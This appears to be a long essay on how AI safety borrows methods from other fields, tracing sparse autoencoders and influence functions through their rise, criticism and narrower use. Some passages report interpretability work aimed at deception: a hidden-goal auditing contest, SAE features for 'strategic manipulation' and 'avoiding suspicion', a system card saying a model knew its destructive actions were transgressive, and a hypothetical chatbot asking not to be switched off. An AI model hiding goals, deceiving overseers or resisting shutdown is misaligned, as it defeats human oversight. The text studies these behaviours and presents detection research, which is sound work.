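| **The groups merge** | Biologists and chemists create biochemistry | A company buys a laboratory and makes its staff adopt the company's methods and vocabulary |
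| **The groups stay separate** | Gravitational-wave physicists learn how astronomers think | Galley slaves row without needing to know that they are moving a ship |

The laboratory example is invented, and the other three come from Collins and colleagues. Boundary objects and interactional expertise both belong in the lower left cell, where groups share only part of their way of working.

Groups that stay separate have several ways to share knowledge. Gravitational-wave physicists sent some members to spend time with astronomers, and these ambassadors could tell their colleagues how astronomers would react to a plan. The physicists also recruited former astrophysicists, who brought their expertise. A third option is to buy a specified product. A contractor can install a seismometer at a gravitational-wave detector without knowing what the detector is for, so the buyer has to supply all the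 understanding.

Collins and colleagues learned the limits of the third option when they hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adjust the program as it came to understand their research. The firm delivered only what the contract specified and charged extra for changes, so they hired a programmer to join the team. They concluded that expertise nobody can fully specify in advance is better brought into the team than bought under contract. An AI company that wants a nuclear engineer's help has the same choice. A commissioned report may be enough if the company already knows what to ask, but the engineer's most useful contribution may be an objection nobody thought to ask for.

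### Objections to the model

Critics have complained that the idea of a trading zone reduces science to a market of people seeking profit. Galison replies that anthropologists know many kinds of exchange, including gifts that nobody repays, and that a peasant community in Panama found the idea of profit almost incomprehensible. His argument requires only that two groups can exchange something while valuing it differently. The reply works because nothing in the history of radar depends on prices or profit.

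Critics also object that the word "trade" suggests a bargain between equals. Galison points out that the physicists at the Radiation Laboratory controlled the programme and had far more prestige than the radio engineers, yet they adopted the engineers' way of calculating. Some linguists have found that when groups of unequal power meet, the weaker group often supplies the grammar of a pidgin and the stronger group supplies the words. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, though he doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

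Critics also say that "language" is only a metaphor here, and that it neglects laboratory equipment. Galison answers that diagrams, algebra and circuit drawings have rules for combining their parts, as languages do, and that some machines can turn a drawing directly into a circuit. This broad definition suits radar well, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a historian will find a language in almost any collaboration if diagrams and software can count as one.

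Two further objections are that there may be no separate cultures to do the trading if every science is already a mixture, and that the term adds nothing if every collaboration is a trading zone. Galison says that groups need only be fairly stable, just as a person remains the same person while the body replaces its cells. He also accepts that the concept sometimes doesn't apply. Physicists in Galileo's time didn't divide into theorists and experimenters, so a historian who looked for trade between the two would be imposing a later division.

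These replies help us decide where the model applies, but not which exchanges will succeed. Galison describes Boyd Fuller's research on water disputes in Florida's Everglades, where farmers, environmentalists, tribal groups and regulators agreed on a limited set of recommendations while keeping their opposing values. He admits that researchers don't know why some disputes progress this way and others fail. The model therefore shares a weakness with Gartner's, which is that it can be made to fit either outcome afterwards. A pidgin may grow or die, just as a technology may leave the trough or stay in it.

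### Is AI safety a trading zone?

The Columbia University sociologists Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal describe AI safety as a trading zone in which governments, universities, companies and non-profits work together and exchange capital. They make this claim in the abstract of *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association. They examined technical experiments, networks of collaborators and job advertisements, and they report that researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds. The abstract gives no figures, so readers can check little of this interpretation.

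Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes an earlier version of the work, based on 168 job postings from the careers site 80000hours.org. Employers wanted both academic rigour and industry innovation, and both independent thought and teamwork. Job postings show what employers hope for, which may differ from what people exchange once hired.

Universities and companies are also a questionable example of a trading zone, because a computer scientist who moves from one to the other keeps most of the same vocabulary. Collins and colleagues reserve the term for cases where people have trouble translating, and call the rest ordinary trade. Methods borrowed from medicine or nuclear engineering are more likely to cause that trouble, but neither the abstract nor the job postings show how AI researchers deal with it.

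*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, and in threats to humanity's survival have merged into one. Members maintain this community partly through web forums and career advice. If this is right, AI safety is more like a single group than a trading zone between several. The two accounts are compatible, since a close-knit community can still trade methods with outsiders, but people who all know one another have less need to explain themselves to a statistician or a safety engineer.

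The best numbers come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the keywords in that author's papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed within one community.

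That figure probably exaggerates the separation. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own community, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure can be higher than both because each collaboration between the communities counts once in the total but lowers both groups' separate scores. The three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned them to a side. The labels create another bias. Authors are labelled by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match even if nobody prefers to work with their own community.

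The study also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps along the chain of co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. This suggests a real but moderate gap. But the study measures the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, and a safety researcher could ignore ethics papers while working closely with neuroscientists.

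Grauwin and colleagues used a method that would suit studying borrowed techniques better. They grouped articles on complex systems by shared references and looked for small groups of papers that connected larger fields. One group, on analysing DNA chip data, made up 2.3% of the papers on neural networks but accounted for 46.3% of the links between neural networks and biology. Grauwin and colleagues treat it as a trading zone built around a tool. A similar study could look for papers that connect AI safety with statistics or nuclear engineering, and for any new work in those fields that cites AI papers.

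Until someone does that study, it is unclear how much AI safety trades with the disciplines it borrows from. Conditions are less favourable than at the Radiation Laboratory. Transformer reports that companies now develop most of the important components of advanced language models, so a university specialist can't easily work alongside the people who build them. Some AI safety researchers hope to create trading zones deliberately, and *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes doing so around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

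### Six questions for every borrowed method

We can test whether either model explains what happened to a borrowed method by asking the same six questions about each model. In the last question, a safeguard is any condition or check that the home discipline attaches to a method, such as an assumption that users must verify or an inspector who can refuse approval. Gartner's analysts and Galison weren't writing about AI safety, so the predicted answers are extrapolations from their work.

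| Question | Hype cycle | Trading zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did expectations rise before any comparison with a baseline? | Yes | Less often if home-discipline specialists took part early |
| 2. Did they fall, and on what evidence? | Yes, because early results disappointed users | Not necessarily, but interest fades if contact between the groups ends |
| 3. Did use recover, and for the original job or a narrower one? | Yes, often for a narrower job | Only if the groups kept a working language |
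| 4. Did home-discipline specialists take part, and did anything flow back? | It makes no difference | Yes for the methods that did well, often with some flow back |
| 5. What shared object or reduced vocabulary carried the exchange? | None is needed | A definite one that both groups used |
| 6. Which of the method's original safeguards came across? | Few at first, and more after failures | Those that fit the shared vocabulary or that specialists brought with them |

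The first three questions mainly test the hype cycle model, which fails if confidence never exceeded what the evidence supported, or if confidence collapsed and use never recovered. The last three mainly test the trading zone model, which fails if methods worked just as well when AI researchers learned them from a textbook and never met a specialist. It also fails if close contact with specialists produced methods that were no better and had no more of their safeguards intact.

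Some histories would count against both models. Engineers who had read only one paper about a method might improve it steadily, with no peak or trough. Or specialists might help adapt a method and agree on a vocabulary for it, but the method might still lose to its baseline and disappear. If most cases looked like these, a simpler explanation would do, namely that methods survive when they beat the alternatives and are easy to use.

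The order of events also matters, because specialists may join a project when its method already works. Evidence that they took part before the first good results would give more support to the trading zone explanation.

Six methods are too few to settle whether involving specialists helps. Suppose specialists took part in three of them, and those three later did best. There are 20 ways to choose three methods out of six, so this would happen by chance once in 20 times even if specialists made no difference. If only two of the three were among the top three, the result would be almost no evidence that specialists help, because chance alone would produce a match at least that good half the time.

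## Sparse autoencoders, from neuroscience and signal processing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's activations as a short list of components, usually called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept, such as legal language or deception, so they can see which concepts a model is using without trusting what it writes. SAEs became the most popular tool in interpretability in 2024 and lost much of their reputation in 2025, when simpler methods beat them at several tasks. Their mathematics comes from a 1996 study of vision.

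### A theory about the visual cortex

Many cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to an edge at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that such cells let the brain describe any natural scene with only a few of them active at a time. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns, and they looked for the patterns and weights that minimised

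cost = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum. The sparsity penalty is higher when the activity is spread over many weights, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The patterns started out random. For each patch, the program found the weights that minimized the cost function, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly. After about 400,000 patches, taken from ten photographs of the American northwest, most of the 192 patterns had turned into short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. The learned patterns matched biology only roughly, averaging 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for the patterns real cells respond to.

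Olshausen and Field checked their result in three ways. They ran principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, on the same kind of images and got patterns that mostly looked nothing like the cells' preferences. They also built artificial images from known patterns and confirmed that their program recovered those patterns. Finally, they found that the trained code was much sparser than the random one it started from.

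The method appealed to engineers too, because the patterns it learned resembled wavelets, the short wave-like functions used in signal processing to represent sounds and images. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, went on to study codes that have more patterns than the input has dimensions, which is the kind of code that SAEs for language models use.

Neuroscientists later questioned whether the cortex could run such a program, since the learning rule seems to require each connection between cells to have information about many distant cells. So a sparse code can reproduce what the brain's cells respond to even if the brain doesn't use the same method. Researchers who apply sparse codes to language models face the same problem, because a code that reproduces a model's activations may not reflect how the model computes them.

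### Three concepts in two dimensions

At each layer, the small language model Gemma 2 2B represents a word or part of a word with 2,304 activations, but it can write about far more than 2,304 things. Individual activations often respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed an explanation in 2022, the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a model can have many more directions than dimensions because only a few concepts are present at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activations x as

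x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a concept's direction, each a is the strength of that concept, and almost all of the strengths are zero.

Olshausen and Field treated images as sparse sums of directions. Their method could be applied to a model's activations because these were assumed to have the same form. Under Humphreys's test for borrowed mathematics, the next step is to check that activations really do have this form. No one can check this directly, because there is no list of the model's true concepts to compare the directions with.

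Suppose a model has two activations and must represent three concepts: cats, law and Paris. Superposition lets it do this by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To find out which concepts are present, we multiply the activations by the matching numbers in each direction, add the products, and replace any negative sum with zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Result for cats, law, Paris | After removing negatives |
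|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, it appears at its true strength. When two are present, they interfere and each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

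### What the autoencoder learns

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them. Its first half, the encoder, calculates the features' strengths z from the activations x. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

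loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty.

The penalty is necessary because several combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the example, the activations (1, 0) could come from cats at strength 1, or from cats at 1.5 with law and Paris at 0.5 each. Both combinations reconstruct the activations perfectly, but with λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first.

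The penalty also distorts the answer. The loss is lowest when cats has a strength of 0.95, because the slightly lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. A worse distortion appears if cats and law often occur together. An SAE with room for a fourth feature could learn the direction (0.5, 0.87), meaning "cats and law", which has a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.2 for the two separate features. The merged feature gives a lower loss even though the model has no such concept.

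The main change from Olshausen and Field's program is the encoder. Their program searched for the best weights for every image, while an encoder calculates them in one step, which makes it practical to process hundreds of millions of words. The one-step calculation is less accurate when concepts interfere. For cats and law together, a search would find strengths of 0.9 each, much closer to the true values than the 0.5 that the one-step calculation gave. A trained encoder can do better than the simple one in this example, but it still has to calculate in one step what the original method found by searching.

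### The rise of SAEs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are older than Garriga-Alonso suggests in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, which credits two teams with inventing them in 2023. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the technique to lecture notes that the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. By 2017 researchers were using an SAE to make word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words, easier to interpret.

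In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues took the new step of applying SAEs to the activations of language models, as did Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. In small models, they found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In May 2024, Anthropic reported doing the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified the feature for the bridge.

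OpenAI and Google DeepMind also invested heavily in SAEs. OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, and DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the enthusiasm to Neel Nanda, the head of DeepMind's interpretability team, and the many young researchers he mentored.

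### The dispute over Anthropic's claims

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, with a probability for each. When the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, he praised its experiments but judged that it had fulfilled only three of his predictions. He scored it at −0.74, meaning that he had expected 3.74 predictions to come true. That shortfall is small, so his numbers alone don't show that the paper was a great disappointment.

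Casper's other objections were more serious. He argued that the paper relied on hand-picked examples and showed no practical task at which SAEs were competitive with other methods. He thought Anthropic oversold those examples with general claims, such as that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models". He had begun to wonder whether the research served the company's image more than safety. As evidence of harm, he cited a policy document in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

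Several people who replied thought he was unfair. One said that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its own false statement, since Anthropic's researchers had clearly said that much remained to be done. Chris Olah, who led the work, had told the *New York Times* that "lots of other challenges" lay ahead. The counter-argument was that Anthropic's headline claims had still encouraged the misunderstanding, and that researchers should write in ways that make such misuse harder. Other replies defended the paper's purpose, saying that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model and that finding out was valuable in itself.

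The most useful exchange was about baselines. One reader asked why using features to change the model's behaviour, as in the Golden Gate example, didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would start with a list of changes chosen in advance and compare SAEs with the many other ways to make them. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because SAEs need so much computing before anyone can use them. Within a year, several groups had run such comparisons.

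### Linear probes and the detection of harmful requests

The usual alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations like the simple classifier in the seismology example. Researchers adjust the weights on examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, until the sum separates the two groups as well as possible. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An SAE learns thousands of features at once without labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

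In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of how well both methods detect requests with harmful intent. They had good reason to expect SAEs to do well, because a probe that uses every activation might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while one that uses only a few meaningful features might learn the real difference and so work better on unfamiliar requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including requests worded in ways absent from the training data.

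Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

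The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which made it slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned the formatting.

Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but wrote that these alone wouldn't have changed their plans. Because other groups had also reported negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much into it. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation, Nanda answered "Basically" when Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research asked whether the team had given up on SAEs.

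Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection much more widely, on 113 datasets. They concentrated on conditions in which ordinary probes struggle: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each dataset they picked the best method from a set of baselines, then added SAE probes to the set and picked again. The difference between the results shows how much a researcher gains from having SAEs available. SAEs won on some individual datasets but gave no consistent gain in any of the four conditions.

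Several promising results for SAE probes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. For instance, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last word or part-word of a text. When the SAE probes could combine information from the whole text, they won on 19.6%, which would have looked like a success, but their share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could use the whole text too.

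The two studies share some authors, including Nanda, so they aren't fully independent. But the researchers had invested in SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues said they had wanted SAEs to win, so any bias should have favoured the method.

Critics replied that even a perfect SAE might lose such tests. For example, a model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts. An SAE would correctly list those concepts separately, but a probe trained on labels could still combine them better. The objection is a good one if SAEs are meant to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues largely accepted it for that purpose, but noted that it leaves SAEs much less useful for practical tasks than people had hoped.

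### Steering and the AxBench dispute

Golden Gate Claude was an example of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both steering and detection with 500 concepts on two Gemma models. In the steering test, another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for being fluent, following the instruction and including the concept. A zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

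These are the average scores for some of the methods they compared. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
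| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The simplest steering method, telling the model in words to include the concept, easily outperformed the others. Linear probes steered even worse than SAEs, so they beat SAEs only at detection. SAEs also detected concepts less well than a method that counts words and uses no information from inside the model. However, Wu and colleagues generated the test texts with a language model, and they note that word counting exploits statistical quirks in such texts.

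The table also shows that the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept. Many SAEs therefore had a useful feature, but its published description was wrong or too shallow. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website where a language model writes a short label for each feature. Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor scores on these labels, which they say often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

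Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on this in May 2026. They matched SAE features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*.

Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which is fair because prompting still performed better, although they claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues started with a fixed list of concepts, as a user with a particular goal would, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with whichever tags the SAE matched well. Their result shows that good features can steer a model, but not that an SAE will contain the feature someone needs.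 They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research more than for products.

### Whether SAEs find real features

An SAE could perform worse than a probe and still represent a model's concepts faithfully. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by making artificial activations from known features, as Olshausen and Field had done with images. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four leading types of SAE on the data and counted how many true features each one found.

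When some features were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as fairly good reconstruction. They found mostly the common features, which is a serious problem for safety because a plan to deceive, for example, would presumably be rare in a model's activations.

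In an easier version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while one of the other types recovered 3. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for training to find false solutions. The design of an SAE can therefore make a large difference, and the poor results for the other three types don't prove that the approach is hopeless.

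They also compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones on real language models. Some of the partly random SAEs had random directions that training could not change. Others had random rules for when each feature was active, or directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how easily a language model can describe and recognise their features, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to what a model says.

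The near tie shows that high scores on the usual tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing. Each of the random versions still had a part that training could adjust. In the version with limited movement, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree turn is enough to bring a direction far closer to a real concept than chance would.

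Garriga-Alonso reads an earlier negative result in a similar way. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features looked just as interpretable when the language model had random weights instead of trained ones. Garriga-Alonso blames the automatic descriptions, which he thinks are still bad at telling a real concept from a vague pattern.

### What happened after the disappointment

Garriga-Alonso argues that the field overcorrected. He calls the history of SAEs a "hype cycle" and says he avoided the disappointment because he never shared the excitement. SAEs hadn't helped with his own research, but he still considers them the best attempt so far to separate a model's concepts. He points out that researchers can measure the part of the activations that an SAE fails to explain and include it in their analysis, so an imperfect SAE needn't mislead them. Much of his case rests on future improvements,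 so it supports funding research on SAEs more than relying on them today.

Nanda's team kept using SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. He cited a study in which SAEs beat all other methods at suggesting hypotheses about collections of text. He also praised an experiment at Anthropic in which teams tried to find a hidden goal trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools won, but Nanda thought the contest was a little unfair, because researchers had spent a year improving SAEs and had not spent comparable time on methods that only study a model's output.

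Anthropic has since begun using SAEs to help check its models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on safety tests published with the model in April 2026, includes a broad assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the card's methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic calculated which features had influenced the model's behaviour so that it could look for signs of deception that the output might not reveal.

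Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 refers back to this work and describes similar checks as routine. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses show the model is aware, while carrying out some destructive actions, that they are transgressive. Such findings depend heavily on whether the features are labelled accurately. If a feature called "guilt" responds to any text about wrongdoing, its activity during a harmful action is weak evidence of the model's attitude to that action. Regular use of SAEs also shows only that Anthropic finds them worth running. To know whether they add anything, we would need an audit in which another team used only probes and conversations with the model.

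### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations rose before most of the comparisons with baselines. The Claude 3 Sonnet work came out in May 2024 and the large comparisons began in January 2025, although Wu and colleagues mention smaller studies from 2024 with mixed results. Some of the enthusiasm was a reasonable bet. Nanda recalls thinking that there was "a decent chance" SAEs were a big deal. Treating SAEs as the main tool of interpretability before they had beaten a linear probe at anything important was overvaluation.

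2. Expectations fell in 2025 because SAEs performed badly against baselines, as the hype cycle predicts. The timing is harder to explain by evidence alone. Wu and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, published in January, but Garriga-Alonso places the turning point at the DeepMind team's announcement in March. Researchers may have been waiting for a prominent supporter to change sides.

3. Use recovered quickly for a narrower job. Researchers had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts and now use SAEs mainly to explore a model or dataset and suggest what to test next. If Nanda is right about the hypothesis study, SAEs have also beaten their baselines at one specific task. The whole sequence took about three years, compared with the five to eight that Gartner considers normal for a technology.

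4. It is unclear whether neuroscientists helped to adapt SAEs to language models. The method seems to have reached interpretability through machine learning courses and papers, and Garriga-Alonso's history of it starts in 2023 without mentioning vision. Jørgensen and Hansen did use a lesson from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues had warned in 2014 that the weights that best detect a brain signal can differ from the pattern the signal produces, so Jørgensen and Hansen take a feature's direction from the decoder and not from the encoder. They also suggest that their labelling method could work on models of EEG data, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. This would be a small flow back to neuroscience, but so far it is only a suggestion.

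5. The exchange with neuroscience needed little more than an equation, since the loss for an SAE has the same two terms as the cost in 1996. The shared objects that mattered most connected AI researchers with one another. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia let university groups study SAEs that they could not have afforded to train. Neuronpedia's short labels worked like a pidgin, in that they were easy to pass on but left out much of what a feature did, and this later accounted for part of the poor scores in *AxBench*.

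6. The original safeguards came across late or only in part. Olshausen and Field had tested their program on data with known components. AI researchers did this too, but Korznikov and colleagues say that earlier tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs in practice have 32 times as many or more. The comparison with a random code was also in the 1996 paper, yet Korznikov and colleagues were still proposing it as a standard check thirty years later. Olshausen and Field's strongest safeguard couldn't be transferred at all. They could compare their patterns with recordings from real cells, which other scientists had made without knowing what the program would produce, and language models offer no such independent record of their concepts.

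## Influence functions, from robust statistics

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to see how far a single bad measurement could distort a result. AI researchers adopted it in 2017 to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They lost much of their confidence in it around 2020, and had changed their minds about what it measures by the time they applied it to large language models in 2023. Its record in AI is longer than that of sparse autoencoders, so it is a better test of whether confidence in a borrowed method recovers after falling.

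The method appeals to safety researchers because they can rarely tell from a model's output what produced it. If a chatbot asks not to be switched off, it may be imitating stories about robots or doing something more worrying, and the training examples that influenced the response could help researchers tell which.

### The formula

Fitting a model means finding the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. If one example, z, counts slightly more, the best weights shift slightly. The influence of z is the rate of that shift:

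influence of z = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient, ∇L(z), lists how fast the loss on z would rise as each weight increased. The minus sign reverses it, because counting z more heavily in training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The Hessian, H, is a square table of numbers describing how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves upwards as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, keeps the shift small in directions where the other examples would soon fit worse and allows a larger shift where they would not. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe this as the other examples' "resistance". To estimate the effect on a particular prediction, they combine the shift with the gradient of the loss on that prediction.

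Suppose ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14. The average is the value θ that minimises the mean of ½(x − θ)², so it can be treated as a model with one parameter. For the number 14, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The curvature is 1, so the influence is 9. Removing one of the ten numbers changes its weight by −1/10, so the formula predicts that the average will change by −0.9. The true change is −1.0, because the other nine numbers add up to 36 and average 4.

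The prediction is slightly off because the formula assumes the average responds in a straight line, and removing a tenth of the data is a fairly large change. With 1,000 numbers averaging 5, the formula would predict a change of −0.009000, and the true change would be −0.009009. The formula works this well because the loss has a single lowest point, simple arithmetic finds that point exactly, and the curvature is the same everywhere.

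Large neural networks lack all three advantages. Their loss has many low points, so a second training run on the same data may end at different weights. Developers usually stop training before the network reaches a low point, so the loss may still curve downwards in some directions and H may have no inverse. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, which means about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian and add a small constant to its curvature, which is called damping. This guarantees an inverse, but it also keeps the estimated weights closer to the current ones.

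### From bad measurements to black boxes

If a typing error turned the 14 into 140, the average of the ten numbers would jump from 5 to 17.6. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, wouldn't change if 14 was already the highest. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) gave statisticians a general way to compare estimators, which are procedures for calculating an estimate from data. Hampel treated influence as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study how well trimmed means and other estimators withstand small disturbances. In 1986, Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues published a 502-page book on the approach, *Robust Statistics*.

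Other statisticians, including Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg, looked for the individual cases that most affected a fitted model. Koh and Liang note that a typical dataset in this work had 24 cases and 10 variables, so researchers could calculate exact answers or work out how large the errors were. Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's influence curve was the right foundation for such diagnostics. The curve relies on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook wrote that it "may be more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics, though it had been valuable for designing robust estimators.

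Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning. They first used it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, for which the formula's assumptions hold, and the method's predictions closely matched the results of removing images and retraining. They then tried it on a neural network that had 2,616 weights and hadn't finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

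Koh and Liang also showed that the method could find problems in training data. In one test, they removed all but four of the young children from a set of hospital records. Three of the four had returned to hospital after discharge, and a model trained on these records wrongly classified many other children. The four had the highest influence scores, 30 to 40 times those of the next patients. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 other variables had larger weights than the one for being a child. In another test, Koh and Liang corrupted 10% of the labels in a collection of emails. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

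These are fair comparisons with simple baselines, but both used models that satisfy the formula's assumptions. Koh and Liang hoped that studying models through their training data would "become a standard part of the toolkit" for complex black-box models, but their evidence for such models came from one very small network.

### The disagreement with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For each network they chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for it, and retrained without each one in turn to compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for a network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs,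 it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

Accuracy also depended on details that a user might not think to check. In a tiny network trained to classify irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Depth alone didn't explain the differences, since some fairly deep networks had correlations above 0.7 on another set of photographs. Each figure comes from a single test image, so the exact values aren't very reliable, but the poor results for the deepest networks are hard to dismiss.

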